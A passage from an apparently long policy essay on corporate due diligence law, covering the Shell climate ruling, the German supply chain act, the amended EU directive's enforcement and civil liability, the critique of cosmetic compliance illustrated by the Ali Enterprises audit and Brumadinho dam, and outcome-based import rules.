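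When the environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell, the District Court of The Hague relied on the general duty of care in Dutch tort law, because it had no vigilance statute to apply, and used the Guiding Principles to help interpret that duty. On 26 May 2021 it ordered Shell to cut the net carbon dioxide emissions linked to its business by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Shell had an obligation of result for the group's own emissions and had to make a significant best effort to reduce those of its suppliers and customers, including drivers who burn its petrol.

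The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions. But Shell had already set a target of halving its own emissions by 2030 from their 2016 level and was making progress, so the judges saw no imminent breach. They found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a particular oil company must reduce its customers' emissions. They also doubted that an order would help the climate if other sellers took over Shell's sales. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

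The 2021 court ordered a result, while the 2024 court recognised a duty of care but refused to set a number for it. Without an agreed number, a court can still find a company's efforts plainly inadequate, as in La Poste, but it is much harder for it to order a particular outcome. That is a reason for legislators to set any such outcome themselves.

### Germany: supervision without civil liability

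Germany's supply chain act of 2021 imposes a duty of effort. In its explanation of the bill, the government stated that companies do not have to achieve a particular result or guarantee one. A federal agency, BAFA, checks compliance and can impose fines. For companies with more than €400 million in average annual turnover, these can reach 2% of worldwide turnover.

Under section 3(3), breaching the act's duties does not itself give victims a civil claim, but any liability that exists independently of the act remains. The legislature wanted the act to be neutral on liability, according to Brunk (2026), *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, a legal opinion written for Oxfam Germany. The prevailing opinion is that judges may not use the act's duties to define reasonable care in an ordinary negligence claim, though Brunk and others would allow it where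 the company itself influenced the danger at its supplier. German judges have had little occasion to decide this question, because German liability law has so far played no role in such cases in practice.

In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the yearly reports required by the act and limit fines to serious breaches. BAFA would then have to request the information that companies now send it, and outsiders would lose a published document of the kind SUD PTT used in France.

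Adapting the German act to the narrowed directive could shrink its scope much further. The act covers about 5,000 companies, but the government estimates that only 150 companies based in Germany exceed the directive's new thresholds. Omnibus I permits such a cut but does not change Germany's obligations under UN treaties. Schönfelder and Streibelt (2025) argue in *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* that narrowing the act might still breach an international obligation not to reduce the protection of social rights. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2026), a German campaign, adds that general references to competitiveness and bureaucracy do not justify such a reduction.

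### The directive's supervisory authorities

By July 2028, each member state must have a supervisory authority that is independent of the companies it supervises. These authorities will together oversee 2,907 companies, according to *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose someone learns that the clothing company in Lisbon has done nothing about the locked fire exits at its supplier. Under Article 26, anyone with objective grounds to suspect a breach can submit a "substantiated concern" to an authority and ask it to keep their identity confidential. The Portuguese authority must assess the concern and explain its conclusion. People with a legitimate interest, which the factory's workers would presumably have, can ask a court or another independent body to review what the authority decides, even if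 it decides to do nothing. The authority can also investigate on its own initiative if it has enough information suggesting a possible breach.

Its investigators can demand information and inspect the company's offices, normally after a warning, which they may omit if it would defeat the purpose. For inspections elsewhere in the EU, they need the local authority's help. The directive gives them no right to enter a factory outside the EU, so they will work mainly from the company's risk assessments, action plans, contracts, verification reports and complaints files. The company must keep such evidence to demonstrate compliance, normally for five years but longer if proceedings are still under way.

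The authority relies on the quality of these documents because it cannot easily inspect the supplier's exits itself. A photograph of an open exit taken on an announced visit is weak evidence, while repeated unannounced visits and confidential interviews with workers would provide stronger evidence. If the authority read only the policy and the supplier's signed promise, it would be judging whether the company followed a procedure, even though the directive tells it to judge whether the company's measures were adequate.

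If the authority finds a breach, it must give the company time to put things right where possible. A company that does so can still be fined or held civilly liable. The authority can order the company to take action, to stop the conduct, not to repeat it and, where appropriate, to provide remediation. Article 25 also lets it adopt interim measures where there is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". The risk of a fire in a factory with locked exits would fit that description, so the authority could act before its investigation ends. However, the order would bind the clothing company, not the factory's manager, and could require only what the company is able to do.

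### Fines

Article 27 requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The maximum fine is now 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or of the group's turnover where the parent qualifies through its group. The 2024 text required countries to set the maximum at 5% or more. For the clothing company, with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine falls from at least €100 million to €60 million.

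In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a fine deters only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of compliance. If proper checks and repairs across all its suppliers would cost the company €6 million, even the maximum fine would justify that spending only if the company expected at least a 10% chance of being fined. Authorities will rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of a fine would have to be higher still.

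The authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the company invested, whether it worked with others, and what it gained or saved by the breach. It must also consider how severe the resulting harm was, so harm can raise the fine even though it does not establish the breach. For example, two companies that ignored the same fire risk could be fined different amounts if only one of them had a factory burn down. The authority must publish its penalty decisions, which remain public for at least five years and could help later claimants.

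### Civil liability after Omnibus I

A fine goes to the state, so the workers burned in the factory need another route to compensation. The original Article 29(1) would have required every member state to make companies liable if they intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end an adverse impact as Articles 10 and 11 required. Claimants would have had to show that the breach had damaged an interest protected by national law, such as life, health or property. A company would not have been liable for harm that only its business partners had caused.

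Omnibus I deleted that rule. Under Article 29(2), victims must still have a right to full compensation, excluding punitive damages, where a company "is held liable pursuant to national law" for breaching its due diligence duties. They must also have at least five years to sue, and that period cannot start until the breach has ended and they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, the essential facts. The cost of suing must not be prohibitive, and claimants must be able to seek injunctions, including urgent ones.

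Courts must also be able to order a company to hand over evidence. A claimant first has to present reasonably available facts that make the claim plausible and indicate that the company holds further evidence. The order must be proportionate, and courts must be able to protect confidential information. The burned workers might obtain the clothing company's inspection reports this way. National law determines who has to prove a breach, and Article 29 does not reverse the burden of proof.

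Commentators disagree about whether member states must provide for civil liability at all. According to the extract from Brunk's opinion published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the prevailing view is that they need not. Others object that this view does not fit the rest of the directive. Under its first article, the directive still lays down rules on liability for violations, and several later articles refer to civil liability under Article 29. These references would refer to nothing in a country that excludes such liability. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz likewise argues that Article 29 still requires effective claims for damages and that German law does not provide them.

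The objection identifies a real inconsistency, but the wording favours the prevailing view. "Where a company is held liable" only states a condition, and the legislators deleted the sentence that would have provided for that liability. In recital 49 of Omnibus I they expect national law to provide effective access to justice, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles omit. Schönfelder and Streibelt are right to call this a missed opportunity for clarification. Luxembourg, for example, has no specific liability rules for this field, and Tageblatt's *Gutachten warnt vor Rechtsvakuum bei Unternehmenshaftung in Luxemburg* (2026) reports that a legal opinion warns of a legal vacuum.

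Article 12 requires a company to remedy harm it has caused and does not mention fault. Victims would therefore be better off than under the deleted rule if they could enforce Article 12 in court, but Brunk thinks they probably cannot. Under the recitals, the supervisory authority can order remediation, while victims who want to sue must rely on the rules on civil liability. If Brunk is right, the workers would depend on the authority's willingness to act for them.

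### The law of the place where harm occurs

A country's courts may be unable to apply its own liability rules to harm abroad, however generous those rules are. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurred generally governs a tort claim. A Portuguese judge hearing the workers' case would therefore normally apply the law of the factory's country. For environmental damage, claimants may instead choose the law of the place where the defendant acted.

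Article 29(7) of the original directive made its liability rules apply even when foreign law would otherwise govern the claim. Omnibus I also deleted this provision. Brunk thinks this deletion may be more damaging than the loss of Article 29(1), because neither the directive's duties of care nor its procedural safeguards apply when foreign law governs. Member states may still give their own rules priority over foreign law, and the Yves Rocher court did so when it applied the French vigilance law to events in Turkey.

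Foreign law can also be worse for the company. In its 2019 Vedanta decision, the UK Supreme Court described several ways a parent company may owe a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary. The parent may have taken over management of the dangerous activity, issued flawed safety guidelines, or trained and supervised the subsidiary's staff. A parent may even owe this duty if it claimed in published material to supervise the subsidiary but did not. Brunk expects courts to apply these criteria to suppliers too, after the English Court of Appeal was open to this in a case against Dyson. A German judge would have to follow such case law whenever the harm occurred in a country that uses English common law.

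These criteria give companies an incentive to keep their distance from suppliers, because a company that trains a supplier's managers and enforces safety rules may acquire a duty it would not otherwise have had. German tort law also ties liability to influence over the danger. Tort law may therefore favour companies that avoid gaining the influence that due diligence would require them to use. A liability rule based on failing to conduct due diligence would remove much of this conflict, because keeping a distance would itself be a breach.

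### Whether countries should legislate anyway

In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (October 2026), the German law professor Giesela Rühl argues that member states should provide for civil liability even if the directive doesn't oblige them to, because this would bring the advantages of private enforcement. She also argues that they should make sure victims can effectively pursue damages claims in European courts. This is as important as providing for liability, since a right to damages is of little use to victims who cannot bring a case.

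The main reason for leaving liability to national law is the one the Commission gave when it proposed the deletion, which was to limit companies' liability risks and let each country decide on conditions such as fault and causation. In the same working document, which Brunk quotes, the Commission conceded that the risk could be higher in countries with rules that favour victims more, including those that impose liability without fault. Opponents of new national rules can add that companies already face supervision and fines, and that separate regimes would let claimants seek the most favourable court and leave companies unsure of their exposure.

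The objection about divergence is strong, but it counts mainly against the decision to delete the common rule, since countries' tort laws differ whether or not they legislate. In a report, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights sees advantages in having the directive state a liability standard, because it would give courts a clearer basis for deciding when a company is liable for its subsidiaries and suppliers. A national rule that applied to harm abroad could give companies some of the same clarity by letting them know which standard their home courts would use.

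The objection about duplication also has some force. Wagner, another German jurist whom Brunk cites, would avoid the duplication by replacing the public duties entirely with effective civil liability. But then no supervisor could step in before the fire, and lawsuits are rare when victims are poor, far away or dead. Supervision and liability serve different purposes, which supports Rühl's conclusion, at least for serious injuries.

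### When following the process protects a company

Due diligence can help a company answer a negligence claim, in line with the commentary to Principle 17, but not a claim based on liability without fault. The directive adds some specific protections, most of them introduced by Omnibus I.

Article 9(4) protects a company that ranked its problems properly, but only from fines. It would not stop the workers still waiting for their overtime pay from suing.

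Articles 10(6) and 11(7) also rule out civil liability for the mere fact of staying with a dangerous partner while the company can reasonably expect its enhanced plan to succeed. The authority or court will have to judge the plan's prospects, so a plan that exists only on paper should not qualify. The articles do not specify who must prove that the expectation was reasonable. Placing that burden on the company would be sensible, because it wrote the plan and knows why the earlier measures failed. Since the protection covers only the "mere fact" of staying, the company could still be liable for other conduct, such as placing rush orders that kept an overloaded machine running.

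By contrast, under Article 29(4), a company that joined an industry scheme, hired independent verifiers or obtained contractual promises "may nevertheless be held liable in accordance with national law". If an auditor had certified the factory a month before the fire, the clothing company could use the certificate as evidence of care, and the workers could answer that the auditor had announced the visit. A judge would have to decide how much weight to give the certificate. But where national law provides no liability, as under Germany's act, Article 29(4) does not give the workers a claim.

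## The criticism that due diligence rewards paperwork

The main criticism of due diligence laws is that they reward paperwork. A judge weighing an auditor's certificate will almost never see the factory, and neither will investors or a supervisory authority that has no right to enter it. They see only what the company can hand over, such as policies, risk maps, audit reports and signed codes of conduct. Outsiders can check documents far more easily than conditions, so a company that wants to look careful gets more for its money by improving its documents. Once most companies in an industry have the same documents, courts and investors begin to accept them as proof of care. A company can then meet its duty on paper even if the factory's fire exits are locked. Scholars call this cosmetic or symbolic compliance, and it is also known as box-ticking.

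### From American discrimination law to European supply chains

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed much of the theory by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination at work but gave employers little idea of what compliance required, and many set up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and eventually in court. They call this process legal endogeneity, meaning that employers shape, through their own practices, the law that is supposed to govern them.

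In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) looked for the effect in a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the mere presence of such structures as evidence that no discrimination had occurred. This is a correlation, and a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited its grievance procedure to justify the decision. Even so, it shows that judges accepted the structures without examining whether they worked.

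*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, lists three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. Due diligence in supply chains meets all three. The word "appropriate" is ambiguous, forced labourers are hard to count, and an industry of auditors, consultants and lawyers sells advice on what the law requires.

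In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) explains why a company might choose an empty programme. American sentencing guidelines reduce a company's penalty if it had an "effective" compliance programme and, as with a duty of conduct, the programme's failure to prevent the offence does not by itself prove it ineffective. But a company can easily copy the visible features of a good programme, and courts struggle to tell whether one really worked, especially after the event. An empty programme makes financial sense if breaking the law is profitable and either penalties are low or detection is poor. Managers can also benefit personally if they collect the gains from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. Krawiec accepts, however, that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

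A numerical example illustrates her argument. Proper checks and repairs would cost the clothing company in Lisbon €6 million, and its maximum fine is €60 million. Suppose it could buy a convincing set of documents for €500,000. If the authority investigates one company in five, detects one in three empty programmes and always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is €4 million. The paper programme then costs €4.5 million in total, less than the honest one. If the law stayed the same but investigators were skilled enough to detect half of the empty programmes, the expected fine would be €6 million and the honest programme would be cheaper by €500,000.

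Ingrid Landau, an Australian labour law scholar, applied the idea of cosmetic compliance to human rights due diligence. Deva (2023), in *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe*, quotes her warning against presuming that the spread of the concept "will necessarily translate into significant improvements" in what companies do. Deva goes further and objects to the concept itself, because it requires no result even where a company directly causes the harm, and because the company or its consultants run the process while the people at risk are only consulted. He gives the example of a steel plant in the Indian state of Odisha, where thousands of farmers opposed giving up their land. The company held a public consultation and offered jobs and other livelihoods, and the project went ahead.

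That example proves less than Deva wants. A consultation doesn't bind the government, which may have good reasons to approve a plant that some residents oppose. The criticism holds only if nothing the farmers could have said would have changed the plan. Deva believes this but does not show it in detail.

He also reviews the due diligence laws of France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and Germany, and finds that none of them bans any activity outright or requires an outcome. A badly drafted law could even make things worse by letting companies use a completed process as a defence against liability. *Rise of mandatory human rights due diligence* (Quijano and Lopez, 2021) likewise warns of "hollow laws" under which process replaces outcome.

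### An audit: Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed about 260 people. The German discounter KiK was the factory's main and possibly only customer, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which works with the victims' families. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for decent work that includes health and safety.

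RINA stated that the audit ran from 22 June to 5 July and took ten days on site. Kamal quotes from its report in *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*. The auditors recorded that there were enough fire extinguishers and workers could reach them, that nothing obstructed the passages to the exits, and that "primary exits and emergency exits are kept unlocked" while people were inside.

RINA had not sent its own staff. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, a local firm called RI&CA carried out the inspections. It lacked accreditation from the body that oversees SA8000 auditors and was known for an unusually high rate of approvals. (The Clean Clothes Campaign is a network of labour organisations and has campaigned against RINA for years.)

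Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* (the title gives an early death count) reports that an investigation by the standard's owner found the auditors had not noticed falsified documents and had been unable to enter parts of the factory. The falsified documents included records of fire drills, according to ISHN's *Audits missed factory hazards 400 workers died*. On the campaigners' account, the auditors also missed hazards in the building. The factory had bars on its windows and too few fire exits. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* adds that it had no working fire alarm system, and an open letter from the Clean Clothes Campaign mentions an accumulation of flammable material. Aleem Ahmed, who worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

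RINA maintains that the factory complied when the auditors visited but no longer did two months later. This is quite possible for the extinguishers and locks, because a manager can change both in an hour. If so, the audit was accurate but did not protect the workers. The explanation is much weaker for the number of exits and the bars on the windows, since factories do not usually lose emergency exits in two months. A Pakistani court convicted two men in 2020 of starting the fire deliberately, but the workers needed a way out regardless of how the fire started.

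The auditor, RINA, has faced few consequences for the mistake. Survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD records that RINA took part in mediation and then refused to sign the settlement. In its final statement, *Italy* (2020), the National Contact Point recommended a "humanitarian gesture" without any admission of liability, along with due diligence suited to risky countries and sectors. RINA also refused to let it publish the conciliator's report. ECCHR concludes that certificates create a great deal of trust at almost no legal risk to the certifier. Having factory owners pay for audits also encourages leniency, because an owner who wants a certificate without the cost of repairs will look for a lenient auditor.

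Better inspectors would not have been enough on their own. Two months after the fire at the Karachi factory, where auditors had reported no danger, another fire killed more than 112 workers at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh. The Clean Clothes Campaign counts Tazreen among the factories that auditors had declared safe, but at least one audit there had found safety violations. ISHN reports that the findings went into a confidential database and that companies failed to take adequate action.

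### A technical certificate: the Brumadinho dam

Engineering certificates can also be wrong, even though an engineer measures soil and water and does not depend on what a manager chooses to show. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, twice declared that a dam holding back mining waste near Brumadinho in Brazil was stable. The dam, which belonged to the mining company Vale, collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people, according to Human Rights Watch.

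The engineers had examined the right danger, liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. The margin against it is measured by a safety factor, the strength of the dam divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. The engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for this dam, though experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The subsidiary signed the declaration anyway and advised Vale to avoid anything that might trigger liquefaction, such as strong vibrations. TÜV SÜD denies that it is legally responsible for the disaster.

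The calculation had shown a worrying margin, but the stability declaration said only that the dam was stable. A regulator who receives only such a declaration knows less than the engineer who signed it. Everyone also missed how little warning there would be. An expert panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers found that the dam liquefied without an earthquake or an explosion, and that its monitoring instruments had shown no significant movement beforehand, so Vale could check them every day and see nothing wrong.

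Human Rights Watch draws a different lesson from Brumadinho, citing it as evidence that companies need binding human rights duties. The two lessons are compatible. Vale would have satisfied a law that required only a certificate, but a law that required adequate care could have made it explain why it kept offices and a canteen directly below a dam with a safety factor of 1.09.

### A contract clause: Wal-Mart's suppliers

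A buyer can also pass its duty to its suppliers by contract without changing its own conduct. Lawyers call this contractual cascading, because each supplier must obtain the same promise from its own suppliers. In the 1990s, the American retailer Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct into its supply contracts. Suppliers had to follow local law on pay and working hours, and could not use forced or child labour. Factory workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua later sued Wal-Mart in the United States, alleging that their employers broke the code and that Wal-Mart knew.

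The workers alleged that Wal-Mart's inspectors announced almost all their visits, with only 8% of audits unannounced in 2004, and that managers coached employees on what to answer. The inspections did not cover Wal-Mart itself. The workers also alleged that the low prices and short deadlines in the same contracts left suppliers unable to meet the code. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims. It read the contracts as giving Wal-Mart a right to inspect, not a duty, and held that the workers could not enforce a promise Wal-Mart had never made to them. The case ended there, so no court tested the allegations.

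Such a clause protects the buyer in two ways, as evidence of care if things go well and by putting the supplier in breach if they don't. ECCHR describes the same contradiction in the textile trade, where brands demand certificates while pressing for prices that make it hard for suppliers to meet the certified standards. The EU directive is meant to prevent this by requiring a company to change its own purchasing where that contributes to harm. But purchasing is harder to check than a code of conduct, which a supervisor can read in ten minutes. To work out whether a deadline caused night shifts, the supervisor needs months of order books and records of price negotiations.

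### The complaint from business

Companies make a similar criticism, that the rules add cost without benefit. Some of the best support for this comes from Krawiec, who objects that rewarding compliance programmes may let offenders off lightly and also forces honest companies to buy them. Even a company whose managers take the law seriously will have violations if it is large enough, and it will face harsh penalties for them if it lacks the usual programme. In one estimate she cites, American companies spent $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results or none. More than 5,000 diversity trainers and consultants were in business by 1995.

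Supply chains make the problem larger. Deva notes that Nestlé has 165,000 suppliers and 695,000 farmers. If each inspector worked 220 days a year, Nestlé would need 750 inspectors to spend one day a year with every supplier, and about 3,160 more to do the same with every farmer. No company will do this, and the Guiding Principles don't require it, but the figures show why a questionnaire is appealing when it costs almost nothing to send.

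The business complaint and the campaigners' complaint therefore both arise because finding out what happens in a factory costs much more than producing documents. Business groups want fewer duties, while Deva wants duties that are harder to satisfy with paperwork.

The limits on information requests are the only cuts in Omnibus I that directly address the business complaint. The companies still covered have the same reasons as before to prefer producing documents to fixing problems, and less frequent assessments save money on the part of the process that is least like paperwork. Deva also points to a benefit that business groups leave out: a binding rule makes it harder for a company to undercut its rivals by ignoring human rights. Whether the other benefits are as small as business groups claim depends on what the rules have changed for workers, which needs to be measured.

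### What defenders can answer

Defenders reply that critics are attacking a poor version of due diligence. The directive requires measures capable of working, so neither an announced audit nor a signed code would meet the standard if it were applied properly. The La Poste judgment is good evidence that a court can look past the paperwork.

This reply rebuts the claim that due diligence laws require only paperwork. It is a much weaker answer to Krawiec's point, which concerns what judges can find out rather than what the law tells them to look for. The guidelines she criticises also required an "effective" programme. A company with better consultants can publish a plan without the visible gaps in La Poste's, so someone will have to check what the company does in practice.

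Outside information can solve that difficulty, and the directive's complaints procedure is one way to get it. Norway's law goes further in one respect by giving anyone the right to ask a company how it deals with its impacts, though Deva doubts that people abroad will find the right easy to use. Outside information might have mattered a great deal at Ali Enterprises, where the auditors needed ten days to record that the extinguishers were in place. A worker could quickly have told them when the managers took the extinguishers down. Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign told Kamal that even the audit industry admits its audits guarantee nothing once the auditors have left, and that workers therefore need to be free to organise and speak.

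But workers who fear for their jobs will not complain, and Deva makes the same point about people trapped in modern slavery. Nolan (2022) argues in *Chasing the next shiny thing* that due diligence may be no more than a distraction unless the people affected help to design it and can obtain remedies. Human Rights Watch accordingly asked, in its July 2026 submission on the directive's guidelines, for safe and accessible ways of consulting workers, unions and local groups. Complaints are also of little use against a danger that only experts can see. The villagers below the Brumadinho dam could not have known its factor of safety. A second engineer with access to the calculations and no contract with Vale would have been a more useful check.

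Another reply is that due diligence has been shallow because enforcement was weak, not because the idea is flawed. In 2020 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies on their human rights record, gave 46.2% of 229 companies no points for due diligence, but most of them had no legal duty to conduct it. Ali Enterprises burned five years before France passed its vigilance law, and KiK faced no such duty in Germany either. Critics cite these cases against the new laws, but they happened without those laws in place.

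The argument is partly right, and the figures for the Lisbon company show how much depends on an authority's skill. But American discrimination law suggests that legal force will not necessarily solve the problem. The law had been binding for decades, and courts could award damages under it, when Krieger, Best and Edelman found judges accepting symbols of compliance. Enforcement helps only if the enforcers can tell a real programme from an imitation. If they cannot, stricter penalties will mainly encourage companies to produce more convincing imitations.

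Deva concludes that some duties should require a result. A company should be responsible for the outcome in its own operations, much as Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argued, and the law should draw "red lines" around activities that no process can make acceptable. He suggests red lines for tobacco and for places such as Xinjiang in western China, where an outside company can neither investigate freely nor change what it finds.

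### Rules that require a result

NOVA BHRE's *Modern Slavery in 2025* distinguishes import bans from reporting and due diligence laws. A ban applies to the goods themselves, so the seller's care does not make them lawful. The EU and the United States now have several rules that depend at least partly on outcomes rather than the seller's care.

| Rule | Required result | Who must prove it | Status |
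|---|---|---|---|
| EU Forced Labour Regulation | No product made with forced labour on the EU market or exported from it | The authority must establish forced labour | In force since December 2024, applies from 14 December 2027 |
| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | No imports made with forced labour, which officials presume for goods from Xinjiang or listed companies | The importer must rebut the presumption | Applied since June 2022 |
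| EU Deforestation Regulation | No listed product from land deforested after 2020 | The company must supply the location of the land and a due diligence statement | Amendment of December 2025 set 30 December 2026 as the start for large and medium-sized companies |
| Labour mechanism of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada | Workers at a particular factory can organise and bargain | The complaining government needs good grounds, and a panel can decide a dispute | In use since the agreement took effect in July 2020 |

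Under the EU Forced Labour Regulation, an authority that suspects a product first asks the company what it has done to find and end forced labour. Good answers may persuade the authority not to open an investigation. If the authority investigates and establishes forced labour, the company must take the product off the market, however careful it was. It can sell the product again once it has removed forced labour from the supply chain. The weakness is that an authority in Brussels bears the burden of proving what happened in a place its officials may be unable to visit.

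The American act reverses that burden. US customs officers presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. An importer can rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, or avoid it by showing that its goods contain nothing from Xinjiang or a listed company. Missing information therefore counts against the importer, whereas under a duty of care it may help a company, which can argue that it took every measure available but could not find out. This difference matters more now that China has adopted rules restricting the supply chain information that the EU directive requires, as *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) reports.

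A presumption does not end the paperwork, however. An importer of cotton shirts has to trace the cotton back through the weaver and the spinner to the field, and somebody can forge the documents for each step. Importers may also divide their supply, sending traceable cotton to the United States and the rest to countries that don't require tracing. The US imports would then be lawful, but no workers would have left a forced labour programme. A 2026 text from MEIG, a master's programme in international governance, says that stricter enforcement regimes do not settle how a company should organise its internal systems to reduce the risk.

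The Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and products made from them. The result it requires suits a performance rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, because an authority can measure it at reasonable cost. The company states the coordinates of the land, and an official can compare satellite pictures of that land from before and after the end of 2020. Officials cannot check for forced labour this way. The regulation also requires producers to have obeyed local law, which is much harder to check by satellite. The EU has repeatedly postponed the regulation's start.

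All these bans can drive companies out of risky regions. An importer that buys coffee from 10,000 smallholders needs the location of every plot, and may find it cheaper to buy from three large plantations instead. The smallholders then lose their customer even if none of them cleared any forest. This objection is serious for coffee, because a patient buyer could have helped the farmers map their land. It is weaker for Xinjiang, because a foreign customer that stays has no real prospect of improving anything where the state itself organises the labour, and the rule is meant to make companies leave. Before banning goods, a legislator should therefore ask whether companies could have done any good by staying. A ban also provides no compensation to the people whose labour made the goods.

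The USMCA mechanism avoids part of this problem by targeting individual factories. If a factory denies its workers freedom of association, the importing government can suspend the tariff preference for goods from that factory alone. Other factories keep theirs, so the penalty gives buyers no reason to leave the country, and the sanctioned factory can regain its preference by letting its workers organise. A union can start the process with a complaint, which provides the outside information that audits lack. García Esteban recommends the mechanism as a model for the EU, which has concluded only four trade agreements since 2022 that allow sanctions for serious breaches of core labour or climate commitments.

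It protects only the right to organise and to bargain, and it works mainly against factories in Mexico. It would not cover a factory with free unions and locked fire exits, although a free union is probably the best protection against locked exits. It also depends on a government willing to act, and workers may lose their jobs if a suspension lasts.

None of these rules would have helped at Brumadinho. A duty of result would have required the owner to keep the dam from collapsing, and a breach would have become clear only when it collapsed on 25 January 2019. Brazil instead set a red line by banning upstream dams, in which builders raise the wall on top of the waste already stored behind it, and ordering mining companies to dismantle existing ones. An inspector can identify an upstream dam without relying on anyone's calculation of its strength. Many companies still missed the original deadline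 for dismantling theirs.

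## What studies show about effects on workers and the environment

Few of the dangers that due diligence laws address are as easy to count as the upstream dams still standing. Companies report activities, such as audits, training sessions and signed codes of conduct. They seldom know how many people at their suppliers were hurt, and the figures they do have can mislead. If workers stop fearing punishment for reporting injuries, a factory's recorded injuries may rise even as the factory becomes safer. Similarly, Bennear and Coglianese observe in *Evaluating Environmental Policies* that for many environmental policies, nobody knows with confidence whether they work, because decision makers often lack carefully collected evidence on what past policies achieved.

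Comparisons between companies are also difficult. France's vigilance law covers only very large companies, which campaigners watch closely and which can afford specialist staff. If their suppliers turned out to be safer than those of smaller companies, the difference might predate the law. Comparing the same companies before and after the law doesn't solve the problem, because their whole industry may have been changing. The better studies therefore compare changes at companies under a rule with changes at similar companies outside it, or choose at random which companies come under the rule first.

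### Benchmark scores

Much of the evidence on company behaviour comes from benchmarks, which score companies on their policies and practices. Fewer than 10% of the world's most influential companies assess human rights risks in their supply chains, and fewer than 5% pay a living wage, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA benchmarks find fewer than 10% of world's most influential companies assess* (2026). The Alliance's earlier release, *90% of world's 2,000 most influential companies failing to ensure human rights* (2024), announced the first results of its Social Benchmark. The 10% and 90% figures do not form a trend, because the first measures a single step of due diligence and the second measures a company's overall result on human rights, decent work and ethical conduct.

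Companies do best on the parts of a benchmark that cost least to meet, as critics of box-ticking would expect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* reports that American companies score an average of 17 out of 100 on KnowTheChain, a benchmark on forced labour. They lead the world on commitment and governance, but their scores drop sharply on recruitment and workers' rights and are below the global average on purchasing practices and remedy.

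The scores can't show whether a law caused any of it. The World Benchmarking Alliance points out that some companies work in high-impact sectors that have had more public scrutiny and have more detailed guidance, so a high score may reflect the sector. The scores also measure steps and policies rather than injuries.

### Pollution planning in American factories

The largest study of a process duty's effect on harm concerns pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals, like the one in Massachusetts. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states with these rules to changes elsewhere. The comparison was essential because the releases American plants reported fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993 anyway.

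Plants under the planning rules reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at source, for instance by using less of a solvent instead of capturing its fumes. This is encouraging for process duties, because planning rules need not require a plant to follow its plan. It fits the case in Coglianese and Lazer's model in which a firm that is made to plan finds the plan worth carrying out, for example because wasting less solvent means buying less of it.

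The main weakness is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which uses differences in when states adopted their programmes, also finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases. But it cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. And states that chose to adopt planning rules may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways.

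Legislators should not assume that a planning rule will keep cutting pollution as fast as it does in its first years. A plant is likely to use its first plan for the cheapest savings, such as covering open tanks, so fewer of them will be left by its fifth.

The result also applies only partly to supply chains. A plant owner controls the tanks and pays for the solvent, but a clothing company does not control its supplier's fire exits, and the supplier's manager may see only a cost in opening them.

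### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

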